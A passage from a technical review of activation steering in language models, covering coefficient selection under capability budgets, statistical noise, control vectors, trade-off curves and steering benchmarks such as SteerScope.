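3. Among the coefficients that stay within a capability budget, choose the one with the largest gain.
4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then test both behavior and capability on unused questions.

The budget applies to the worst of the three benchmarks:

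α\* = argmax G(α), subject to min L_k(α) ≥ −ε

Here G is the gain, ε is the budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and L_k is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy change on benchmark k. If a coefficient lowers accuracy by 0.5 points and the interval extends 1.2 points either way, L_k is −1.7, so the coefficient fails the 1-point budget but passes the 3-point budget. A coefficient of 0 is always allowed, so the procedure can result in no steering.

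Statisticians call this kind of check *non-inferiority testing*. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the test assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. A coefficient can therefore fail because it does harm or because the data are too noisy to rule harm out.

### How many settings survived

A frozen setting passed if its gain on the test questions was clearly above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget on new questions.

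| Budget | Nonzero settings chosen | Behavior held | Capability held | Both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The gains barely changed between the validation and test questions. Across the 109 distinct settings, counting those that recur across budgets only once, the average gain was 0.125 on validation and 0.124 on test, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Selection bias was evidently small, which makes sense because each direction had only four nonzero coefficients to choose from, and the capability budget often ruled out the one with the highest gain.

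The chosen strengths failed most often on capability. With a 1-point limit on capability loss, four of Mistral's five nonzero settings held, but none of Llama 2's three did. With a 3-point limit, the number that held ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5. The benchmark closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other models, so a limit based on one benchmark would have missed damage on another.

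### Why the strictest budget fails most often

Sampling noise can make a harmless setting fail an accuracy check. Suppose steering turns some right answers wrong and the same number of wrong answers right, so true accuracy doesn't change. If a share d of n answers changes, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(d/n). With 1,500 questions and d = 10%, the confidence interval extends 1.6 points below the measured change. If the whole interval must stay within a 1-point loss, the setting passes only when measured accuracy happens to rise by at least 0.6 points.

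The table gives the chance that such a harmless setting passes all three benchmarks on the new questions, calculated with Raj's sample sizes (1,500, 1,172 and 1,500) and assuming that errors are independent across benchmarks.

| Answers that change | 1-point budget | 3-point budget | 5-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 82% | nearly 100% |

Only settings that pass on the selection questions are frozen, and some may pass by luck and then fail on the new questions. Noise alone could therefore produce a survival rate as low as the one Raj found at 1 point. Some settings may also have done real harm, but we can't separate that harm from noise using the survival counts. Raj also warns that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds.

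A strict budget needs many more questions. If 10% of answers change, a single benchmark needs about 7,800 questions to give a harmless setting an 80% chance of passing a 1-point budget. Having too few samples can make passing impossible, even when no answer gets worse. *RidgeFill* (2026), a study of faster prompt processing, calculates that 138 samples can't support a 2-point claim in that case because they can't rule out a failure rate of 2.15%.

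### Whether the gain comes from the behavior's direction

A gain that holds on new questions could still come from any disturbance of similar size. Raj compared each of the 109 settings with 20 vectors of each of three kinds:

- Random vectors of the same length.
- Random vectors scaled to change next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount.
- Vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within pairs.

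All three kinds of comparison vector had average gains near zero. The real vector beat nearly all of the random vectors of equal length at 105 settings, nearly all of the random vectors with equal side effects at 92, and nearly all of the label-swapped vectors at 79.

The figure for label-swapped vectors may be lower because some of them resemble the real vectors, not because the real vectors are weak. In *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a quarter of the label-swapped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. If every pair's difference points roughly the same way, random swaps mostly cancel the differences, but what remains often lies along the same line, so rescaling it to full length can nearly recreate the real vector or its opposite. Four of the 320 label-swapped vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it.

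Luo and colleagues also found that a vector can have a real but unintended effect. They steered two models to resist users' mistakes, then tested them on 64 facts, with the user wrong in one version of each prompt and right in the other. When the user was wrong, steering improved both models on both measures. But in three of the four combinations of model and measure, it also made results worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the models contradict users in general. This would have looked like success in a sweep that tested only prompts with mistaken users.

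### What the protected benchmarks missed

Raj further tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points. That drop was more than three times the budget, although every setting had met the budget on the selection questions for the three protected benchmarks.

One possible reason is that the protected benchmarks only require the model to compare given answers, while GSM8K requires it to write out a solution. Steering acts on every token of that solution, and one early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

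Only 14 of the 56 individual results on GSM8K show a clear drop, and the intervals for the other 42 include zero. This is weak evidence that those 42 settings are safe, because the test had only 64 problems. If steering changes the outcome on 30% of them, the interval extends about 13 points either way, so a real 10-point loss would often go undetected. The average over all settings is more reliable, but it still contains some noise because every setting used the same 64 problems.

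The effect of steering on behavior also carried over unevenly to new subjects. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either language research or politics, kept the chosen layers and coefficients, and tested each vector on the other subject. Of 16 results, 14 moved in the intended direction, nine clearly. For the nine vectors that clearly worked on their own subject, a median of 46.5% of the gain carried over to the other subject. Hallucination steering moved answers on TruthfulQA in the intended direction in seven of eight cases.

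### From multiple choice to free writing

Raj also had the models write open-ended answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer showed the behavior, without information about how the answering model had been steered.

| Behavior | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
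| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy kept the expected order. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination. Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings, so small differences should be read with caution.

Even when rerun with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 didn't finish 7 of 24 answers when steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. Raj removed these prompts from all three conditions before judging, so the averages leave out the most obvious failures. The protected benchmarks couldn't have detected this because none of them requires the model to finish a text.

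Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a similar mismatch between multiple-choice and open-ended answers with the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for two Llama 2 models. Steering toward refusal increased it substantially in multiple choice but did not increase it in open-ended answers. Steering toward sycophancy increased it only in open-ended answers. The judges' scores correlated closely with human scores on 180 answers (0.927), so poor judging is an unlikely explanation. However, the steering strengths differed between the two formats, which may explain part of the mismatch.

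Some vectors may also push the model toward an answer's letter more than toward its meaning. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then reassigned the letters. Under all five new assignments, steering pushed the model toward the old letter more than toward the intended meaning. On a different dataset of moral judgments, meaning had the larger effect. When a vector mainly pushes toward a letter, tuning α on the original format may select a strength that works only with that format.

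### One calibrated setting under changed conditions

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested frozen settings under a wider range of conditions in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. Earlier work cited in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) had already found that steering often generalized poorly, even to minor rewordings.

The benchmark chooses one coefficient for each method on each model. For each candidate coefficient, it computes the average probability of the target answer on each of several calibration datasets, then takes a fixed quantile of those averages. It picks the coefficient with the highest value at that quantile. If the quantile is low, a coefficient must work on most of the datasets to score well.

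When nearby coefficients score almost the same, Ding and colleagues prefer one from a stable part of the curve to an isolated peak. Here is an invented example:

| α | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The highest score is at a coefficient of 12, but nearby coefficients don't score well. A coefficient of 6 scores only 0.01 lower, and the coefficients on both sides of it also score well. The preference for a coefficient with high-scoring neighbors applies only when scores are nearly tied, and the benchmark doesn't define how close they must be.

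For contrastive activation addition (CAA), this procedure selected a coefficient of 1 on all four models. For three other methods, including a probe-based one called ITI, it selected 20 on three of the models and 2 on Gemma-7B. Each setting then faced three tests:

- **Control:** the target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 above the unsteered model. Accuracy also rises by at least 5 points, and the variance across questions is at most 0.02.
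- **Capability:** average accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by no more than 2 points.
- **Robustness:** under the worst of six changed conditions, the probability of the target answer is at least 80% of its original value.

The changed conditions include translation into Chinese, different answer labels, added instructions, unusual encoding of the question, and vectors built from fewer examples. Only refusal steering with CAA and ITI went through all six:

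| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | Capability change (points) | Worst share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | +1.50 | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | −11.25 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | −6.00 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | −1.75 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.25 | 75% |
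| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | +0.25 | 83% |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | −5.25 | 72% |

All eight settings failed the control test, partly because it requires both a minimum gain and a final value of at least 0.70, which are hard to achieve together. The Llama models exceeded 0.70 but started so high that they gained too little. Llama-2-13B would have had to reach 0.82 to gain enough. Gemma-7B gained enough but ended below 0.70.

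All four CAA settings passed the capability test, and all four ITI settings failed it. But the selection rule is based only on the target behavior. ITI might have passed with a smaller coefficient, and researchers using a budget like Raj's would have looked for one.

Gemma-7B with CAA was the only setting to pass the robustness test, mainly because its score started low. It fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while Llama-2-7B with CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.51. Guessing between the two possible answers gives about 0.5, so neither setting kept any useful control. The test requires a method to keep at least 80% of its original score, so a method that drops to 0.5 still passes if it started at 0.625 or below.

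The share kept can also fall because the model can't understand an oddly encoded question, which moves its score toward 0.5 whether or not the vector still works. Comparing the steered and unsteered models under the same condition would separate this failure from a failure of the vector. Most conditions did much less damage than the worst one, and the average share kept was between 87% and 98%.

### When the best strength changes with the task

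A frozen setting's test score is an honest estimate for similar prompts, but it doesn't reveal whether another strength would work better on different ones. In this invented example, a researcher chooses α = 2 on short questions and then uses it for emails and summaries:

| Combined score | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Emails | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
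| Summaries | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At α = 2, the score falls from 1.2 on short questions to 0.7 on both emails and summaries. Retuning the strength for emails restores the score to 1.2. For summaries, no strength raises the score above 0.7, so the researcher needs another vector or another method. The researcher can't use the short-question curve to tell these cases apart, however many coefficients it includes, or a single test on each new task at α = 2.

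Steering vectors can behave differently across tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tuned its writing-style vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them for emails and summaries. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, while tweet style became much stronger on both models. Some of these shifts may come from the scoring, because the study also changed the judge and the rating scale between tasks. It didn't repeat the sweep on the new tasks, so we don't know how much retuning would have helped.

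Tuning on the original prompts can also make a useful vector look ineffective. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge cues in their written reasoning, with α fixed at 5. On Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on the GPQA dataset. Vectors built from any of the datasets worked on GPQA, including those that had no effect on the data they were built from.

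A steering strength can keep producing the target behavior on new data while output quality drops. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose steering factors on English prompts and applied them unchanged in four other languages. The target concept often survived, but relevance and fluency suffered more. A strength that passed a quality check in English might therefore fail it in Korean. Before using a strength on a new task, a researcher can test it there alongside one weaker and one stronger coefficient, scoring both behavior and quality. If either alternative does clearly better than the original, the strength needs retuning.

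## Drawing and comparing whole trade-off curves

A *trade-off curve* plots the concept score against the quality score for every coefficient in a sweep. It shows how much the quality score drops as the concept score rises, and it lets readers compare methods even when their coefficients have different units.

### Building the curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on one set of prompts at every coefficient, including 0.
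2. Average the concept scores and the quality scores at each coefficient, and plot each pair as a point.
3. Write α beside each point and join the points in order of α.
4. Mark the *Pareto frontier*, the settings for which no other tested setting is at least as good on both scores and better on one.
5. Draw an interval around each point for both scores.

The prompts have to be the same at every coefficient, because an easier batch could make one strength look better than its neighbors. Readers also need each point on the curve labeled with its α so they can use the setting they prefer.

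In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) published every point of their sweeps as numbers. They used difference-in-means vectors to steer three models of about 3 billion parameters toward 100 AxBench concepts, with ten instructions per concept. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, graded the answers on concept, fluency and relevance, each from 0 to 2. Quality in the table below is the harmonic mean of fluency and relevance for each answer, averaged over all answers.

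| Factor | Pythia, concept | Quality | Qwen2.5, concept | Quality | SmolLM3, concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.73 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
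| 1.5 | 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On Pythia, raising the steering factor from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but cuts quality from 1.01 to 0.25. Ten of the eleven nonzero factors leave quality at 0.25 or below, so the sweep has only one nonzero point where the text is reasonably good. A line drawn between the points for 0.2 and 0.4 is mostly a guess, and testing a few factors in that gap would be more useful than testing all those above 1.

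On Qwen2.5, the factors from 3 to 6 are not on the frontier, because a factor of 2 gives both a higher concept score and higher quality. Unsteered Qwen2.5 isn't on the frontier either, but only because a factor of 0.2 scores 0.02 higher on concept and 0.01 higher on quality, and differences that small are almost certainly noise.

Intervals help identify such cases. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which introduces the SteerScope benchmark, calculates them by drawing 5,000 random samples of its concepts, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the scores for each sample. It uses the same sampled concepts for every factor, so an unusually easy sample raises the whole curve instead of one point. The intervals reflect variation from the choice of concepts, but not from retraining the methods, generating new answers or grading them again.

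### Reading the curve at equal quality or equal behavior

Two methods can be compared fairly by fixing one score and reading off the other. As Heyman and Vandeputte do, the researcher picks a quality q and interpolates between the tested points just above and below it:

C(q) = C₁ + (C₂ − C₁) · (Q₁ − q) / (Q₁ − Q₂)

Here C₁ and Q₁ are the scores at the higher-quality point, and C₂ and Q₂ are the scores at the lower-quality point. Swapping C and Q in the formula gives an estimate of the quality left at a chosen level of behavior. The estimate is more accurate when the two points are close together.

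The SmolLM3 sweeps show why comparing whole curves is better than comparing methods at equal factors. At a factor of 2, difference in means scores 0.89 for concept and 0.19 for quality, while a probe vector scores 0.51 and 0.69. Each method is better on one score, so this comparison doesn't show which has the better trade-off. But at a factor of 1, difference in means also scores 0.69 for quality, and its concept score of 0.80 is 0.29 higher than the probe's at a factor of 2. At the probe's concept score of 0.51, interpolation gives difference in means a quality of about 1.27, compared with the probe's 0.69.

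When two curves cross, neither method is better at every level of behavior. For example, Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a model that learned during pretraining to read a separate list of features that the coming text should have. The factor scales this list rather than a steering vector. At factors of 4, 5 and 6, the model's concept scores are 0.57, 1.00 and 1.31, with quality at 1.28, 1.23 and 1.19. Its curve crosses the Qwen2.5 curve at a concept score of about 0.74 and a quality of about 1.26, so Qwen2.5 with a steering vector writes better answers when the effect is mild, and Mancelle-3B does when it is strong.

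The curves cross mostly because the models start at different quality levels. Unsteered Qwen2.5 has a quality score of 1.77, while unsteered Mancelle-3B has only 1.33. At a concept score of 0.61, Qwen2.5 has lost 0.30 points of quality and Mancelle-3B about 0.06. Someone choosing a model should compare the absolute scores, but a researcher comparing the steering techniques should also plot each model's quality loss from its unsteered baseline.

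### Prompting and fine-tuning as single points

Prompting and fine-tuning usually appear as single points, because most studies run them at one setting. To compare a steering curve with one of these points, the researcher finds the curve's concept score at the point's quality, then the curve's quality at the point's concept score.

On Qwen2.5, a prompt scores 1.19 for concept and 1.70 for quality. At that quality, difference in means scores only about 0.37 for concept, and no steering factor raises its concept score above 0.97. On Pythia, the prompt scores 0.45 for concept and 1.39 for quality. Difference in means can exceed that concept score, but by then its quality has fallen to about 1.11. LoRA fine-tuning does much better, with 0.89 for concept and 1.38 for quality.

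A table of each method's highest concept score would leave out most of this. On Pythia, difference in means reaches its highest concept score, 1.11, at a factor of 6, where its fluency is 0.03. A version of the model fine-tuned to follow a list of attributes in its prompt has almost the same concept score, 1.13, but a fluency of 1.06.

Prompts vary in strength, even though they have no coefficient. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested two kinds of prompt on Gemma-2-9B. A prompt that a language model wrote for each concept raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04, both on scales from 0 to 2. A fixed instruction to include the concept "even if it is not related to the question" raised the concept score by 1.45 and lowered relevance by 0.51. These results give two points on a trade-off curve for prompting, and a series of increasingly insistent prompts would add more.

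### SteerScope: 23 methods on two models

SteerScope is the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 23 methods and a random control on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. Nineteen of the methods change the model's activations. The other four are two kinds of prompting, LoRA, and full fine-tuning, which the study had the resources to run on only 20 of the 500 concepts.

The benchmark has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answer expresses the concept, and three measure how well a method carries over to other languages or copes with different training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

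- **Writing:** fluency and relevance to the instruction.
- **Ability:** MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (easy mathematics problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check).
- **Safety and reliability:** TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, the success rate of harmful requests, and the rate of refusing harmless ones.

For each side-effect metric j, the study divides the loss by the metric's range R_j, then gives all eleven equal weight:

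D(α) = (1/11) Σ [M_j(0) − M_j(α)] / R_j

M_j is the score, reversed where necessary so that higher is better. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges. The study plots the composite against concept expression, so lower is better on that axis of its curves.

On both models, no activation method exceeded the concept expression of the prompts written for each concept without a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method that steers at every layer, came closest. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

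The finding doesn't mean that prompting is better than A-PSR at every level of behavior. A-PSR produced more of the concept and did more damage, so neither dominates the other. The study's separate test on English prompts shows the difference on the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
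| Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

A-PSR has the best combined score of the three. It produces nearly as much of the concept as the fixed instruction and loses much less relevance. A team might therefore choose A-PSR if it needs the concept in almost every answer, but would choose the written prompt if it mainly wants useful answers.

To check whether the result depends on weighting the eleven metrics equally, the study also drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often another setting beat the written prompt on both axes. With every set of weights equally likely, this happened in fewer than 0.2% of draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it happened in about 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. The result is therefore robust for someone who cares about many side effects,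 but less so for someone who cares about one or two.

Reweighting can't undo the other effects of averaging. If fluency fell from 2 to 0 and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.09, less than A-PSR's, although the text would be unusable. Improvements also offset losses in an average. Some weak steering improved MMLU accuracy on the smaller model, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A model reduced to nonsense might look safer, because nonsense rarely helps with a harmful request. Xenos and colleagues avoid some of this in their plots by using the lower of fluency and prompt adherence as the quality axis. SteerScope's appendix does so by plotting each side effect separately.

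### Where the curve starts and stops

SteerScope's main plot ends each curve at its highest concept expression and leaves out methods that never reach 0.2. Beyond that peak, more strength usually lowers both quality and concept expression, so few of those settings are worth using. The cutoff also makes a plot of many methods easier to read. But it hides how quickly a method's output degrades past the peak, which matters if the best strength varies between prompts. The study's appendix has the complete sweeps.

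The rule also shortens some curves much more than others. On SmolLM3, it would end the difference-in-means curve at a factor of 1.5, removing five settings that produce almost entirely broken text. On Pythia, the concept score keeps rising as the text becomes incoherent, so the curve would continue until quality drops to 0.03.

A quality threshold is another way to shorten a curve. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) joins points with a line only where the score for fluency and format is above 4.0, and shows the others as unconnected markers. This highlights the usable settings and keeps the rest on the plot, but the length of each line depends on the threshold.

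Unequal grids can end a curve before the method reaches its limit. SteerScope tests 14 factors for most methods, but only five for FLAS, from 1 to 3. Jin and colleagues had found that the concept score for FLAS on the smaller Gemma kept rising up to 4. On the larger Gemma, the selected factor for PCA, linear probes and one related method was 5, the top of their grid. Larger factors might have extended these three curves, so the comparison may understate how well the methods perform. The same is true of Mancelle-3B, whose concept score rose by 0.31 over the last step of its sweep while quality fell by only 0.04.

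The layer also affects the curves. When a method steers at only one layer, SteerScope uses layer 20, to match earlier work on three of the methods. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. Another layer could give some methods a better curve.

### One factor, five languages

For its tests on languages and training data, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses the factor with the highest average combined score on the full set of English prompts. In the paper's words, this choice "may introduce some optimism". With 5,000 answers per factor, the bias would be only about 0.01 points under the assumptions of the earlier examples.

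The study then ran each method at its fixed factor on English prompts and on translations into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It measured gains and losses against the unsteered model in the same language. *Retention* is the gain in combined score in the four other languages divided by the gain in English. Results for the smaller Gemma include:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Other languages | Relevance loss, English | Other languages | Fluency loss, English | Other languages | Retention |
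|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

In languages other than English, difference in means and HyperSteer kept their full effect on the concept but did about twice as much damage as in English, or more. On a trade-off plot, their points would move toward lower quality without moving along the concept axis. FLAS lost more than half of its concept gain. Of the 13 methods whose English gain was large enough to calculate retention, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and nine lost more fluency.

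A method can have high retention even when its gains are small. On the larger Gemma, linear probes had the highest retention, 1.23, but their combined gain rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. A-PSR had a lower retention of 0.96, but its gains were much larger, at 1.18 and 1.13. The test also uses only one factor, so without a new sweep in each language it can't distinguish a worse trade-off from a badly chosen strength.

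### Matching the angle before comparing quality

Aparin and Gaintseva match steering methods on the activations instead of the output, to test whether two methods do different amounts of damage when they turn the activations equally far toward the concept. They measure the turn by the cosine between the steered activation and the steering direction, which they call the "concept score", although no judge grades text to produce it.

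The comparison works as follows:

1. Choose a target cosine of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
2. For methods that can set the cosine of each token exactly, use the target directly.
3. For methods with one global strength, such as ordinary addition, find the strength whose average cosine equals the target. Binary search does this by repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer.
4. Measure the target behavior, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

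The most informative comparison is between rotation, which keeps each activation's length, and addition with a separate α for every token, which lets the length grow. At high target cosines, rotation raised perplexity much more and often lost more MMLU accuracy. Since both methods give each token the same cosine, the difference in length must have caused this.

However, keeping the length fixed does not fully explain the results. Ordinary addition behaved much the same whether or not the researchers restored the original lengths afterward. At high targets, turning every token by the same angle raised perplexity far more than ordinary addition with restored lengths did, although both methods preserve length and had the same average cosine.

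Two methods can produce the same average cosine but treat individual tokens very differently. For example, one might bring every token to a cosine of 0.5, while another brings half of them to 0.2 and half to 0.8. The second could do more damage if harm rises steeply at high cosines.

Equal cosines also don't guarantee equal behavior. Rotation reached the highest task scores even at a target cosine of 0.5, so comparing only perplexity at that target would ignore its stronger effect. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore plot task improvement against perplexity for each dataset. Per-token addition gave a good trade-off at strong settings on all four datasets. Matching the cosine helps explain why methods differ, but a user choosing between them needs to compare them at equal behavior.

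### When each method has only one setting

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared one setting per method instead of whole curves. They tested prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods on four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They generated 1,000 short texts for each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, with every combination of method and model.

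On the base models, steering that expressed the concept well also made the text much less fluent and relevant, while prompting and fine-tuning preserved both qualities better. All three steering methods, however, beat prompting and fine-tuning at reducing toxicity. On the instruction-tuned models, steering barely increased expression of the concept. Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering.

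A single setting can't fully support that conclusion, because the weak end of a trade-off curve also combines a small effect with nearly perfect fluency. Castillo and colleagues swept the instruction-tuned SmolLM3-3B, one of the same models, and found that it does respond to stronger steering, but with a large loss of quality. A factor of 0.4 raised its concept score only from 0.29 to 0.34, while a factor of 1 raised it to 0.80, with quality falling from 1.71 to 0.69. The two studies used different layers, concepts and judges, so this doesn't refute the finding. A sweep of both versions of each model would show whether instruction tuning changes the curve or just the strength needed. Macocco and colleagues themselves recommend a sweep where a method allows one.

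### A quality axis that misses the damage

Macocco and colleagues also tested which low-compute measures can replace a judge's fluency grade. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the perplexity of the generated text had a rank correlation of 0 with fluency. Repetition is very predictable, so its perplexity is low. A text that kept repeating "Carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the good question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had one of 50.31. On a plot with perplexity as the quality axis, the repetitive text would look much better than the question.

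The *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. Written twice, it has six out of twenty, or 0.3. The measure works here because these methods mostly fail by producing repetitive text. It would not detect fluent text that is false or off the subject. The ratio also falls as texts get longer, so the texts being compared should have similar lengths.

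The result applies when a separate model computes perplexity on the steered model's output. Aparin and Gaintseva instead measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so repetition in its output can't lower their figure. But their method doesn't evaluate the answers a user would read.

A judge's strictness can also affect scores on the quality axis. In Castillo and colleagues' check of 150 ratings, the judge gave 126 answers a fluency of 1, and people gave 73 of those a 2. An answer with full relevance and a fluency of 1 has a harmonic mean of 1.33, which is Mancelle-3B's unsteered quality. Much of the distance between the model's curve and the top of the scale may therefore be due to the judge's strictness.

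### Averages that fit no concept, and lucky frontiers

Most published curves average over concepts at equal α, including those of AxBench and SteerScope. This can make a method's trade-off look worse than it is for any single concept. Here is an invented example with two concepts:

| α | Concept A: behavior | Quality | Concept B: behavior | Quality | Average behavior | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
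| 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

On the average curve, a behavior score of 1.6 comes with a quality of about 1.1, but each concept reaches 1.6 with a quality of 1.8 at its own best α. For a user who tunes α for each concept, it is better to average the concepts' behavior scores at the same quality and state how many concepts never reach that quality. Plotting a few individual concepts as thin lines behind the average would show how much they differ.

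The Pareto frontier has a statistical problem, because noise alone can create one. Suppose 14 coefficients have exactly the same true scores, and the measurement errors are independent, both between coefficients and between the two axes. The expected number on the frontier is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14 ≈ 3.25

By definition, quality on a frontier falls as behavior rises, so these three or so lucky points would look like a real trade-off. Castillo and colleagues' probe vector on Qwen2.5 comes close to this. Across the eight steering factors from 0 to 2, its concept score stays between 0.28 and 0.30 and its quality between 1.75 and 1.78. Only factors of 1.5 and 2 are on the frontier, and either would appear to be better than not steering.

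Testing more coefficients gives a method more chances to produce a point that scores well by luck, so a frontier from 14 settings has an advantage over one from five. To remove this advantage, a researcher can use half of the prompts to find the frontier settings and plot those settings' scores on the other half.

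## Reducing a curve to one number

A results table has no room for a curve from every method, so researchers often summarize each curve with a single number. The number may be the curve's slope, its maximum, the steering strength at which it reaches that maximum, or the area under it. Which of two methods ranks higher can depend on which number a study reports.

### The steerability slope

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called *steerability*, which later studies have adopted. The paper steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets of two-choice questions. For each question, it computed the *logit difference*, the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. It averaged this difference over the test questions at each of seven multipliers (−1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5,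 1 and 1.5) and fitted a straight line to the seven averages. A vector's steerability is the slope of this line.

Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero, the least-squares formula simplifies to

s = Σ λ · m(λ) / Σ λ² = Σ λ · m(λ) / 7

where λ is the multiplier and m(λ) is the average logit difference. The unsteered average drops out, so the slope measures how much steering changes the behavior, not how common the behavior was to begin with. The averages at ±1.5 count three times as much as those at ±0.5.

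Tan and colleagues test a vector on a new kind of prompt by dividing its slope on those prompts by the slope of a vector built from them. They call this ratio *relative steerability*. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the slope to rank 36 behavior datasets, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses the slope to measure success.

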